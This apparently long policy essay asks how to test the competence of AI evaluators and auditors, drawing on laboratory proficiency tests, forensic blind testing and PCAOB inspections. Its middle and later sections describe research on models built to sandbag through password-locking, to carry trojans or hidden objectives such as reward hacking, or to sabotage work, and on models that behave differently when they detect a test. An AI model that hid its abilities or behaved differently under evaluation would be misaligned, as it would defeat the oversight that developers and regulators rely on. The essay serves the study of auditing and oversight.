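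Even a strong team may miss something. The Network notes that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and can do so without mentioning it. The organiser should therefore treat the reference as a minimum, such as "at least 60 per cent", allowing for sampling error. It could mark down an evaluator whose result was well below this. If another evaluator reported 70 per cent, the organiser should check whether the extra successes were genuine. If they were, it should raise the reference and score everyone again. Models built with a known hidden ability would provide a firmer reference.

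### Why laboratories must not compare answers

A proficiency test loses its value if the participants work together. A laboratory that sees a neighbour's result can recalibrate its machine and run the sample again until the two agree. Under the rules set out in a decision by the US Department of Health and Human Services, clinical laboratories may not discuss their results with one another before the reporting deadline or send a test sample elsewhere for analysis, and they must document every step of their work.

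For tests that don't require a proficiency programme, CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) suggests splitting a patient's specimen with another laboratory and comparing the results. But it tells laboratories never to split a proficiency test sample.

Under the federal rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a laboratory that intentionally sends a test sample to another laboratory may lose its certificate for at least a year. CMS makes an exception for a first referral that was part of the laboratory's normal written procedure for confirming patients' results, which it treats as improper but not intentional.

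The rules used to be harsher, and they could punish honesty. The Dark Report (2012), a trade publication, reported that CMS threatened to revoke the licence of Ohio State University's medical centre laboratory after the laboratory disclosed that it had inadvertently referred test samples. Congress gave CMS more discretion later that year. The resulting rule replaced automatic revocation and a two-year ban on the laboratory's owner with three levels of sanction (HCCA, 2014). The harshest is for laboratories that repeat the offence or report another laboratory's results as their own. According to G2 Intelligence's *CMS Divides PT Sanctions into 3 Categories, Limits Reach of Ban*, these laboratories lose their certificate and their owner or operator is banned, each for at least a year. This change is a useful precedent because the US House draft on licensing AI auditors carries a similar risk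 of punishing those who report their own mistakes.

### Blind tests

Even an honest laboratory may give a test sample to its best analyst or check the result twice. A blind test avoids this because the staff think the sample is ordinary.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 study in which researchers sent laboratories one set of declared test samples and another set that resembled routine work. The laboratories missed more substances, and reported more that were not there, when they did not know they were being tested. Equipment has improved greatly since then, so the size of the difference may have changed, but laboratories still have the same reasons to take extra care over a declared test.

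Blind testing remained rare. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), which works mainly for the city's police, said that analysts in every crime laboratory in the United States knew when they were taking a proficiency test. It had started its own blind programme in September 2015. Its quality staff invent a case, prepare the evidence and deliver it through the police property room. Some police officers let the staff use their names on requests, so an analyst who looks up the case finds a real officer.

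By the end of 2018 they had submitted 973 such cases, and the laboratory had completed 901, all satisfactorily. Analysts recognised 51 as tests. In another 40, firearms examiners knew they were checking a colleague's work but didn't see the colleague's conclusions. In the remaining 810, analysts apparently took the test for ordinary work, and no failures were recorded. If those cases were representative and the marking was sound, the true failure rate was probably below about 0.4 per cent. This figure combines tasks as different as measuring alcohol and copying text messages, so it can't show how reliably the laboratory does any one of them.

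The marking was fairly generous, since Hundl and colleagues counted every completed case as satisfactory. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination. In another, an analyst captured only part of some text messages. The laboratory changed its procedures after both incidents. An ordinary proficiency test starts with a sample on the analyst's bench, so it would not reveal mistakes like the missed box, which happen between stages of the work.

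The quality staff also made mistakes. They contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs when the staff expected only cocaine. The organiser of a test for AI evaluators should likewise investigate an unexpected result before deciding that the evaluator is wrong.

Analysts recognized some tests from clues such as handwriting too neat for a police officer, batches of consecutive case numbers, and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody using it would leave them. The quality staff began writing some forms with their other hand. An analyst who correctly identifies a test gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who guesses wrong pays a dollar. This encourages analysts to report their suspicions, which helps the staff improve the tests, but it also makes analysts look harder for tests.

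A good blind programme includes samples with nothing to find, to test for false alarms. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 blind cases from the Houston programme, 89 of which contained no alcohol.

In firearms examination, a record without errors can hide many inconclusive answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 cases up to June 2021 in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they called 225 of the 558 determinations with a known answer (40.3 per cent) inconclusive. The rate was 31 per cent for pairs from the same gun and 74 per cent for pairs from different guns, of which they ruled out only 37 of 143. "Inconclusive" was often the right answer, because the quality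 staff had deliberately made some of the evidence poor. An AI evaluator could also avoid errors by answering "we could not tell" whenever the work is hard, so the organiser should publish the rate of inconclusive answers alongside the error rate.

In 2018, supplies for blind tests cost most of Houston's departments less than purchased open tests. The exception was toxicology, which spent $28,901 on supplies for blind tests and $1,765 on open tests. Staff time is the main cost, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a blind testing programme needs at least two full-time employees.

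An AI scheme would need a company willing to commission an ordinary evaluation on the organiser's behalf, much as Houston's police officers lend their names to blind tests. This seems feasible for customer service chatbots, which many companies buy and have tested. It would be much harder for a frontier model, because the few evaluators who test these models often know the developer's staff. Houston aims for blind tests equal to 5 per cent of completed casework. At that rate, an evaluator with 20 jobs a year would get one blind test a year, so it would take years to estimate that evaluator's detection rate. Combining the results of many evaluators would give an estimate for the whole field sooner.

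### When governments tested the same model

The closest thing to a proficiency test in AI is a series of joint exercises by the network of government institutes that wrote the guidance on elicitation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group was then called, describes the first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. All three gave it school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and reading questions, some unanswerable, from the SQuAD2.0 benchmark. The American institute also tested it in 14 languages.

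| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics results should have been almost identical. All the institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. Yet their first results were 6.5 points apart, when the American margin of error was 0.5. After sharing code and records, the institutes traced the differences to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text they allowed it to write. Both are ordinary mistakes that a customer reading the final report would not see. They happened on an old, easy benchmark, and there are many more chances to make them when testing an AI agent that works for hours.

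The gap in reading had a different cause. The American institute spent longer refining its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, while the others gave basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points higher than Britain's. If the aim was to find out what the model could do, the American result was probably the closest. But the average of the three was 77.8, almost exactly Singapore's score, so judging by consensus would have put the American institute as far off as the British one. Nor would anyone have been identified as a poor performer, because when z-scores are calculated from the ordinary average and standard deviation of three participants' own results, none can exceed 1.15, however bad a result is.

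The rules for clinical laboratories forbid them to debug a test with their rivals and then change their answers. For the institutes, doing this was the purpose of the exercise, and it probably taught them more than a score would have. A future exercise could include both scoring and joint debugging if each institute sent its first results to an organiser in confidence and shared code only after the organiser had scored them.

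A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as other participants.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, larger exercise on AI agents, run by the same nine members. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other members labelled the results in their own languages. This shared the work efficiently but gave little information about how much the institutes' results would have differed if each had run the tests itself.

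It did show that scoring can be a large source of error. Two other AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human annotators labelled the same cases. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The humans counted this as a failure, but some of the judges passed it because the agent had not finished the task. If all the disagreements were in the same direction, even 15 per cent would move an agent's pass rate by 15 points, far more than the σ of 4 in the example above. The humans did not always agree with one another, and some were more willing than others to label a case impossible to judge.

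The other half of the exercise was closer to a proficiency test. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the same two open models on one set of 40 hacking tasks and another of 79. They agreed on the same starting configuration, with ten attempts at each task and the same limit on how much text the model could process. Each institute then varied different settings, such as the randomness of the model's answers or the tools it could use. The analysis compared the models and settings rather than the institutes, so it does not show which institute's measurements were most accurate.

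Some of the tasks were faulty. The instructions for one referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the agent's ten attempts to fail. On the larger set of tasks, signs of problems with the test environment appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. A more capable model might have worked around these problems, but these two models' scores may have been too low. Evaluators who ran the same faulty tasks could have agreed closely on the wrong figure, so a proficiency test organiser should confirm that every task is solvable before sending it out.

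The institutes also found that letting the models process more than about a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models work with, produced almost no further successes. Seah and colleagues caution that this may not hold for more capable models or other tasks. An organiser would have to check the token limit for each new model, because a limit that was high enough for earlier models may stop a newer one partway through a task.

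The Network has since concentrated on guidance. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reported that a meeting in December 2025 had led to a preliminary consensus on how to run automated evaluations, and the guidance on elicitation followed in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes plans for more guidance, particularly on agents, but does not announce another joint exercise. Common guidance should remove some accidental differences between evaluators. It could also make them more likely to share blind spots, and only a test with a sound reference value would reveal those.

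Evaluators embedded in AI companies could provide the next comparison. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier developer to embed several evaluation organisations. The signatories want evaluators to be free to explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. But if each organisation covers a different risk, their results cannot be compared. A developer could ask two of them to measure the same ability separately and give their results to a third party before talking to each other. If one reported 30 per cent and the other 60 per cent on the same tasks under the same conditions, they could go through the transcripts together to see whether the first had missed something or the second had counted successes that were not real.

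## Can auditors find faults that were planted for them?

Planted faults avoid the main difficulty with proficiency tests for AI evaluators, because the organiser knows the right answer. The organiser gives auditors a mixture of faulty and sound systems without telling them what the fault is, then scores their reports and records how much time and access they had.

### From card payments to AI models

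The payment card industry already uses a test of this kind. Merchants that take card payments online often have to hire an approved vendor to scan their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. The PCI Security Standards Council, the industry's standards body, approves these vendors. Its *Validation Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors (ASV)* sets requirements for the vendor, its employees and its scanning software. The vendor must also sign a compliance test agreement. In the test, the vendor scans a prepared network with known flaws and reports what it finds. Vendors must requalify to stay on the approved list.

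This kind of test suits scanning because a scanner mostly looks for flaws that people have already described, so the organiser can choose a representative set and write down the right answers. An auditor of an AI model, however, may have to find a behaviour that nobody has seen before.

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI, an early attempt to test fault-finding in AI models. The faults were trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. For example, a trojan might make a road-sign classifier misread any sign with a certain sticker on it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams wrote detection software and sent it to testers, who ran it offline on clean and trojaned models that they had withheld from the teams.

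A detector's perfect score on planted faults shows little about how well it finds faults of a different kind. In one round, the four best detectors separated clean language models from trojaned ones perfectly. When the testers later tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst result was little better than guessing, though a similar change in another round made only a small difference. Some detectors did well on one round's models and badly on another's. Clean models also caused false alarms when they had picked up weaknesses resembling trojans during ordinary training.

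### What human auditors found

TrojAI tested software, but more recent experiments, called auditing games, have tested people. One group prepares a model with a hidden problem, and another group investigates it without knowing what the problem is. Marks and colleagues described an influential early game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams in that game discovered that the model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way a training process scores a model's answers.

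The UK AI Security Institute then ran a harder game with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise a model that sandbags, meaning it hides its abilities during tests. An evaluator who trusted such a model's results could declare a dangerous model safe.

The organisers prepared five models, two made to underperform and three sound ones. They made the two underperform with password-locking, an existing technique that makes a model do badly unless its input contains a particular password. Entering the password lets the organisers prove that the model has the ability. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to decide which models were underperforming. They read the models' test answers, tried different prompts, and used probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal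 activity.

The auditors classified one model out of five correctly. They thought each of the three sound models was more than 90 per cent likely to be underperforming, partly because the organisers had given some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. They were confident in recommending only one model for deployment, which was one of the two underperformers.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both underperformers, although the auditors didn't have time to try it on every model. This showed them that the model they had recommended was underperforming, and made them less suspicious of one of the sound models. But they also lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other underperformer, and finished with two correct verdicts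 out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that training the remaining models would probably have corrected two more.

These auditors were specialists who had prepared their methods in advance, so the result is a serious reason to doubt favourable reports on models that may be hiding something. It is less informative about ordinary models, because the organisers were trying to fool the auditors. In a trial game, where the organisers made little effort to fool the auditors, simple methods mostly worked, though the auditors still missed one underperformer.

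Auditors did much better when the faulty models did not try to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two sound models. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with the models. An Anthropic researcher who normally does this job then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32.

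The game tested one member of Anthropic's staff, who had tools and access that most outside auditors lack. It shows that this kind of audit can catch a blatant saboteur. Treutlein and colleagues note that the game did not test saboteurs that hide their intentions or behave well when they recognise a test.

### AI agents as auditors

Human auditors can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer the second time. An AI agent can start each attempt with no memory of the previous one, so researchers can run it many times and measure its success rate much more precisely.

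In July 2025, Anthropic researchers described three such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One played the game in which three of four human teams had succeeded. It succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it settled on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. They had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar game might be lower.

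Another of their agents held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced. The last agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had specified, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This job was easier because the agent had been told what to look for.

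AuditBench is a much larger collection of planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

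When the agent could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs, but its success rate varied widely between faults. It identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. A buyer who saw only the average would not know that the agent usually misses the second fault.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2025. Current models are much more capable and would probably do better, so AI auditors' scores go out of date quickly. The models they audit are also becoming more capable, and perhaps better at hiding things.

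### Separating skill from access and tools

A high score may come from a skilled auditor, good tools, generous access or a lot of time. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed only its tools. The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and raised the success rate from 35.5 to 58 per cent. The worst lowered it to 22.3 per cent. That tool altered the audited model's internal activity to make the model more honest, but the model then often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

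The agent also failed in some runs where it had a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the best tool, the agent never used it. In other runs, the tool produced the right evidence but the agent misread it. One planted behaviour was to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for excessive agreement with the user and gave the wrong answer. An auditor needs to be skilled at both choosing tools and interpreting their results.

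Access seems to have helped in the British game, since training exposed an underperformer that the auditors had previously recommended. But they also had 80 more hours with models they already knew, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from access alone. To measure skill, an organiser should give every auditor the same access, tools and hours. Each auditor could then examine a fresh set of models with their own tools, and the difference in scores would show roughly what those tools add.

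The organiser should also repeat the test with the kind of access that clients normally allow. A firm might find most faults when it can train the model and inspect its internal workings, but far fewer when it can only send prompts, so a buyer needs the score for the access the firm will have in the actual audit.

When a firm uses an AI agent, the agent may do most of the work. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, the AI auditor's own report and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two and had usually recorded it in its notes on individual conversations. But it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. The human researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

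A firm's score therefore applies only to the combination of people, agent and tools that was tested. The organiser could test the agent alone and then the firm using the agent, and the difference between the two scores would show what the firm's staff contribute. If there is no difference, the buyer may as well run the agent without the firm. The firm should retake the test when it changes the underlying model, even if its staff and procedures stay the same.

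Buyers should also ask which agent a firm uses. If two firms use the same one, they will tend to miss the same faults, so a second opinion is worth less than it appears.

### How many faults a test needs

An auditor who finds every planted fault has not necessarily shown much. Suppose that an auditor's true detection rate is d, and that the test contains n faults that are independent of one another. The chance of finding all of them is d^n. The usual 95 per cent lower limit is the detection rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

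lowest plausible detection rate = 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted faults, all found | Detection rate supported at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | at least 37% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 29 | at least 90% |
| 59 | at least 95% |

The researcher who caught all three saboteurs could therefore have a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent for faults of that kind, and the agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours could have one as low as 39 per cent. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from ten models and a single team of auditors.

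Other industries have set a clear target for detecting flaws. NASA expects inspections of critical metal parts for spacecraft to show, with 95 per cent confidence, at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a flaw of a specified size. An inspector who found all 29 flaws in a test would meet that standard.

Requiring a perfect score means that good auditors will often fail. An auditor with a true detection rate of 95 per cent, well above the target, has only a 23 per cent chance of finding all 29 faults. A longer test can allow some misses and give the same confidence. The auditor can miss one fault out of 46, or two out of 61, and the 61-fault test raises this auditor's chance of passing to about 41 per cent. Publishing the score and its margin of error is usually better than announcing only a pass or a fail. If an auditor finds 24 of 30 faults, the best estimate of its detection rate is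 80 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 61 and 92 per cent.

The auditors in the British game spent 32 person-hours per model in the first phase. At that rate, a test with 29 faulty models and 29 sound ones would take about 1,860 person-hours, or nearly 12 weeks for a team of four. It would measure the detection rate for only one kind of fault.

NASA sets standard flaw sizes for common inspection methods, large enough that most certified inspectors should detect them, so that each inspector doesn't have to take a test. These sizes are based partly on a programme in the early 1970s in which inspectors from several companies looked for a large number of flaws (Prosser, 2023). Where the standard sizes don't apply, inspectors may have to take an individual test and repeat it periodically.

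AI auditing could copy part of this approach. Researchers could test a method with many auditors, and each firm would then need only a shorter test to show that it can use the method properly. This would work best for methods that leave little to the user's judgement. Such methods might include training a model on one correct example and measuring the improvement, but would not include open-ended red-teaming.

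The same guidance on metal inspection suggests that results are better reported as a curve than as a single number. AFGROW, a source of technical guidance on cracks in aircraft structures, recommends including as many cracked sites as the organiser can afford, and assumes that larger cracks are more likely to be detected. The curve shows how the detection rate changes with crack size. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to crack size is probably how often the fault appears. An organiser could plant faults that appear in half of conversations, in one in a hundred and in one in ten thousand, and report how the detection rate falls as the faults become rarer.

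### Why a test needs sound systems

A detection rate alone can make an auditor who suspects everything look competent. In the first phase of the British game, the auditors' detection rate was 50 per cent, but they also flagged all three sound models. Without those models in the test, there would have been no way to tell that their suspicions were almost worthless.

AI auditors can report hidden behaviours that nobody planted. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI auditor examined answers from a model with no added hidden behaviour. The auditor correctly concluded that there was none in only 49 per cent of attempts with one prompt and 53 per cent with another. When it raised a false alarm, it often reported a vague, harmless-sounding goal that could describe almost any model.

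Suppose 30 per cent of systems have a serious fault, as in the earlier examples, and an auditor flags 80 per cent of the faulty systems but also half of the sound ones. About 59 per cent of this auditor's warnings would be wrong. Developers would soon learn to ignore its warnings, including the correct ones.

AuditBench's main results do not measure how often an auditor reports faults that do not exist. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to look for one and can make ten guesses. This is a sensible way to compare tools, which is what Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to do, but a client would have little use for audits that always listed ten possible faults, at most one of them real.

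The number of fault-free systems in a test matters as much as the number of faulty ones. An auditor that raises no false alarms on ten fault-free systems could still have a false alarm rate of 26 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no more than about 5 per cent, the auditor would have to examine 59 fault-free systems without raising a false alarm.

The sound systems also have to resemble the faulty ones. Treutlein and colleagues' two sound models misbehaved more often than Anthropic's released Claude models, which made the auditor's job harder and more realistic. If they had behaved as well as the released models, anyone could have picked out the saboteurs from their average scores. Organisers should therefore alter the sound models in similar ways, so that auditors have to find the fault itself and not just signs of tampering.

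A model counts as "sound" if the organiser planted nothing in it. It may still have real faults, as TrojAI's clean models did, and an auditor who reports one deserves credit. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares errors that AI auditors reported in benchmarks with corrections made by human experts. In one case, the official solution silently left out two samples that the instructions didn't mention. All five AI models found this, but the experts had missed it, so the scoring did not count it as a match. As with the contaminated cocaine sample in Houston, the organiser should check an unexpected finding before marking it as a false alarm.

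### Are planted faults like real ones?

The main objection to these tests is that an auditor that finds planted faults may still be bad at finding natural ones. A planted fault usually comes from brief extra training on a single behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this changes a small part of the model and can leave traces that auditors' tools pick up easily. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find. If so, the tests make auditors look better than they are.

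Tests with planted faults could also underestimate an auditor. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, and they warn that such models may be harder to detect than ones that start underperforming by accident. A model that decided for itself to hide an ability might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, but their models had no such plan.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules. On average, the models kept 86 per cent of the original model's score for conversation quality but only 47 per cent of its score for the naturalness of its reasoning. The paper also found, across 19 models from another collection, that a tool for reading a model's half-formed answers recovered the planted behaviour better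 when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (correlation 0.76). An organiser who tests a tool on damaged models could therefore reject one that works well on normal models.

Sometimes the planted fault is barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did. Only seven passed. An auditor who reported no fault in one of the other six might have been right, but a simple marking scheme would count that as a miss. Sheshadri and colleagues had checked that all their larger models showed the behaviour more strongly than the original model, which is an easier standard to meet.

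Most of these problems are reasons to check planted faults before using them. An organiser can measure how often each fault appears and whether the model still works normally, and discard any model that fails either check. Planting the same fault in several ways also helps. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for models trained by the easiest method to audit and 22.2 per cent for models trained by the hardest. The same auditor would therefore have scored, on average, more than twice as high on a test that used only the easiest method as on one that used only the hardest.

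The objection is also weaker for low scores than for high ones. An auditor who misses a blatant saboteur is unlikely to catch a subtle one, however planted and natural faults differ. Easy planted faults can therefore screen out incompetent auditors, even if they can't show which of the remaining auditors would find the faults that matter most.

Some faults look the same whether they are planted or real. An organiser could give auditors the files of a fictional company in which the risk assessment leaves out an obvious danger, someone has backdated a test record, or a customer service agent has access to a payroll database it doesn't need. These faults would also test auditors of management systems, whose work the experiments on hidden behaviours barely cover.

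A test can also use known natural faults, as *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* does. These are realistic by definition, but there aren't many of them, and auditors may have read about the most famous ones. Nobody has a complete list of a system's natural faults, so the organiser can't calculate what share of them an auditor finds. A sensible test would include a few natural faults alongside the planted ones. If auditors who score well on one kind also score well on the other, the planted faults are probably a fair substitute.

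The setting also has to be realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that when an AI auditor invents a situation from scratch to see how a model behaves, the situation may be contrived or inconsistent, and the model may notice that it is a test. The paper's method instead has the model continue from a record of a real coding session. An auditor that uses crude scenarios may see good behaviour that the model would not repeat in ordinary use. A planted-fault test would reveal this weakness in the auditor only if the planted fault disappears when the model suspects a test.

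Auditors, like laboratories, may take extra care when they know they are being tested, especially when so many of the systems are faulty (40 per cent or more in the games above). Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage so that screeners never know when a test is coming. Similarly, a developer could occasionally give its embedded evaluators an altered model without warning, with a regulator's knowledge. The evaluators would have to agree to such tests in advance, and someone at the developer would need to be ready to explain the test before a false alarm escalated.

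### Keeping the answers secret

A planted fault is useful only while the auditors don't know about it. Members of a human team may tell colleagues about it or take that knowledge to another firm. After the first phase of the British game, the organisers didn't tell the auditors how they had done, so the same five models could be reused in the second. Withholding results works for a few weeks within one team, but not for a licensing test that many firms take over several years.

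Even if an AI agent remembers nothing between attempts, its developers can keep adjusting it until it does well on a known set of faults. Its score will then exaggerate how well it does on others. The agent's underlying model could also learn the answers from published papers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues released their AuditBench models and training data for anyone to use. This is valuable for research, but it makes a firm's success on AuditBench weak evidence of competence for a regulator.

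TrojAI offers a way to measure leakage. Teams could submit software repeatedly and see how it scored on one hidden set of models, which might have let them work out what was in the set, so the testers kept another set in reserve. For the teams they examined in one round, scores on the first hidden set were not much better than on the reserve set, so the teams had apparently not exploited their repeated attempts. The software often scored better on the models used to train it than on either hidden set, a sign that the teams had partly fitted it to those examples. The organiser of a test for auditors could similarly mix old faults with new ones, since an auditor who finds nearly all the old faults but few of the new ones has probably seen the answers.

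Secrecy makes the test harder to check. Other researchers found that six of 13 AuditBench models did not reliably show their planted behaviour, which they could discover only because the models were public. If a regulator kept its test models secret, an auditor that failed could not show that a planted fault was missing. An independent reviewer could check the models before the test, and the regulator could publish them afterwards and never use them again. The regulator would then need a steady supply of new models, and many of the people who know how to build them work for the organisations that would take the test.

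## What does checking an auditor's finished work reveal?

Checking auditors' finished work shows what they did for a paying client under an ordinary deadline, whereas planted faults show what they can do on a set problem. It also doesn't require anyone to build special models. Financial auditing has the longest record of such checks. For more than 20 years, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

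### How the PCAOB inspects an audit firm

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an inspection of 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 because of signs of risk, 12 at random, and four for a team studying particular topics, such as work the firm had sent to offshore centres. They read only part of each audit, mostly the areas that were complex or had caused trouble before. They looked at revenue in 51 of the 64.

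An audit file records what the auditors did, what evidence they gathered and how they reached their opinion. The inspectors read it, question the audit team, and notify the firm in writing of any apparent failure. Part I.A of the published report covers the most serious failures, in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence for it. The firm can dispute a draft of the report with the PCAOB's board, then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the findings.

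Three of the 64 Deloitte audits appeared in Part I.A. In one, for a seller of everyday consumer goods, the auditors had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue, and one of their samples was too small. An AI auditor could easily make the same two mistakes by trusting a developer's safety logs without checking that they are complete, or by drawing a conclusion from 20 test conversations.

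A Part I.A finding doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong. Inspectors have the auditor's file and the client's public disclosures, but no direct access to the client's managers or books, so they often can't tell.

The public doesn't see everything the inspectors find. The report identifies clients only by letter, and the PCAOB withholds criticisms of a firm's quality control system if the firm deals with them within 12 months. In March 2026, the PCAOB published more of an earlier report because the firm had missed that deadline (PCAOB, 2026). Withholding criticisms on this condition gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it hides the information most useful to a buyer, since a weakness in quality control can affect every audit a firm does.

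### What the deficiency rates measure

The usual measure of a firm's performance is its deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits that appear in Part I.A. The table gives the combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), using figures from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

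| Inspection year | Big Four audits in Part I.A |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025, Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5 per cent, PwC 9 per cent and KPMG 13 per cent. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent. Auditors of brokerage firms had a rate of 66 per cent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Ho (2026), in *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*, reports that inspectors across the countries in an international survey of audit regulators found at least one fault in 35 per cent of the audits they examined.

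These rates are poor estimates of a firm's average quality because inspectors favour risky audits. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, 200 of them risky, and 20 per cent of the risky audits and 5 per cent of the others are deficient. The firm's true rate is 8 per cent. If inspectors choose 48 of the risky audits and another 12 at random from the whole firm, they should expect to find that about 18 per cent are deficient. The next year they might concentrate on a different risk that the firm handles well, and the published rate would fall even if the firm had not improved. The PCAOB warns that its selections are not a representative sample and that its results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms.

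Choosing audits by risk is still a sensible way for a small staff to find bad work. The random selections are better for estimating the average, but there are too few for a precise estimate. None of Deloitte's 12 random audits in 2025 appeared in Part I.A, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 22 per cent. A regulator of AI auditors could choose some audits for risk and others at random, and publish the two sets of results separately. It could also combine several years of random selections before estimating a firm's rate.

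### Better audits or easier inspections?

The fall from 20 to 8 per cent in one year is hard to explain by chance. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds at about 1 in 14,000. It calculates that if the earlier improvement had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent. It suggests that the PCAOB's board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Its main evidence is that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, because the law keeps disputes over draft findings confidential.

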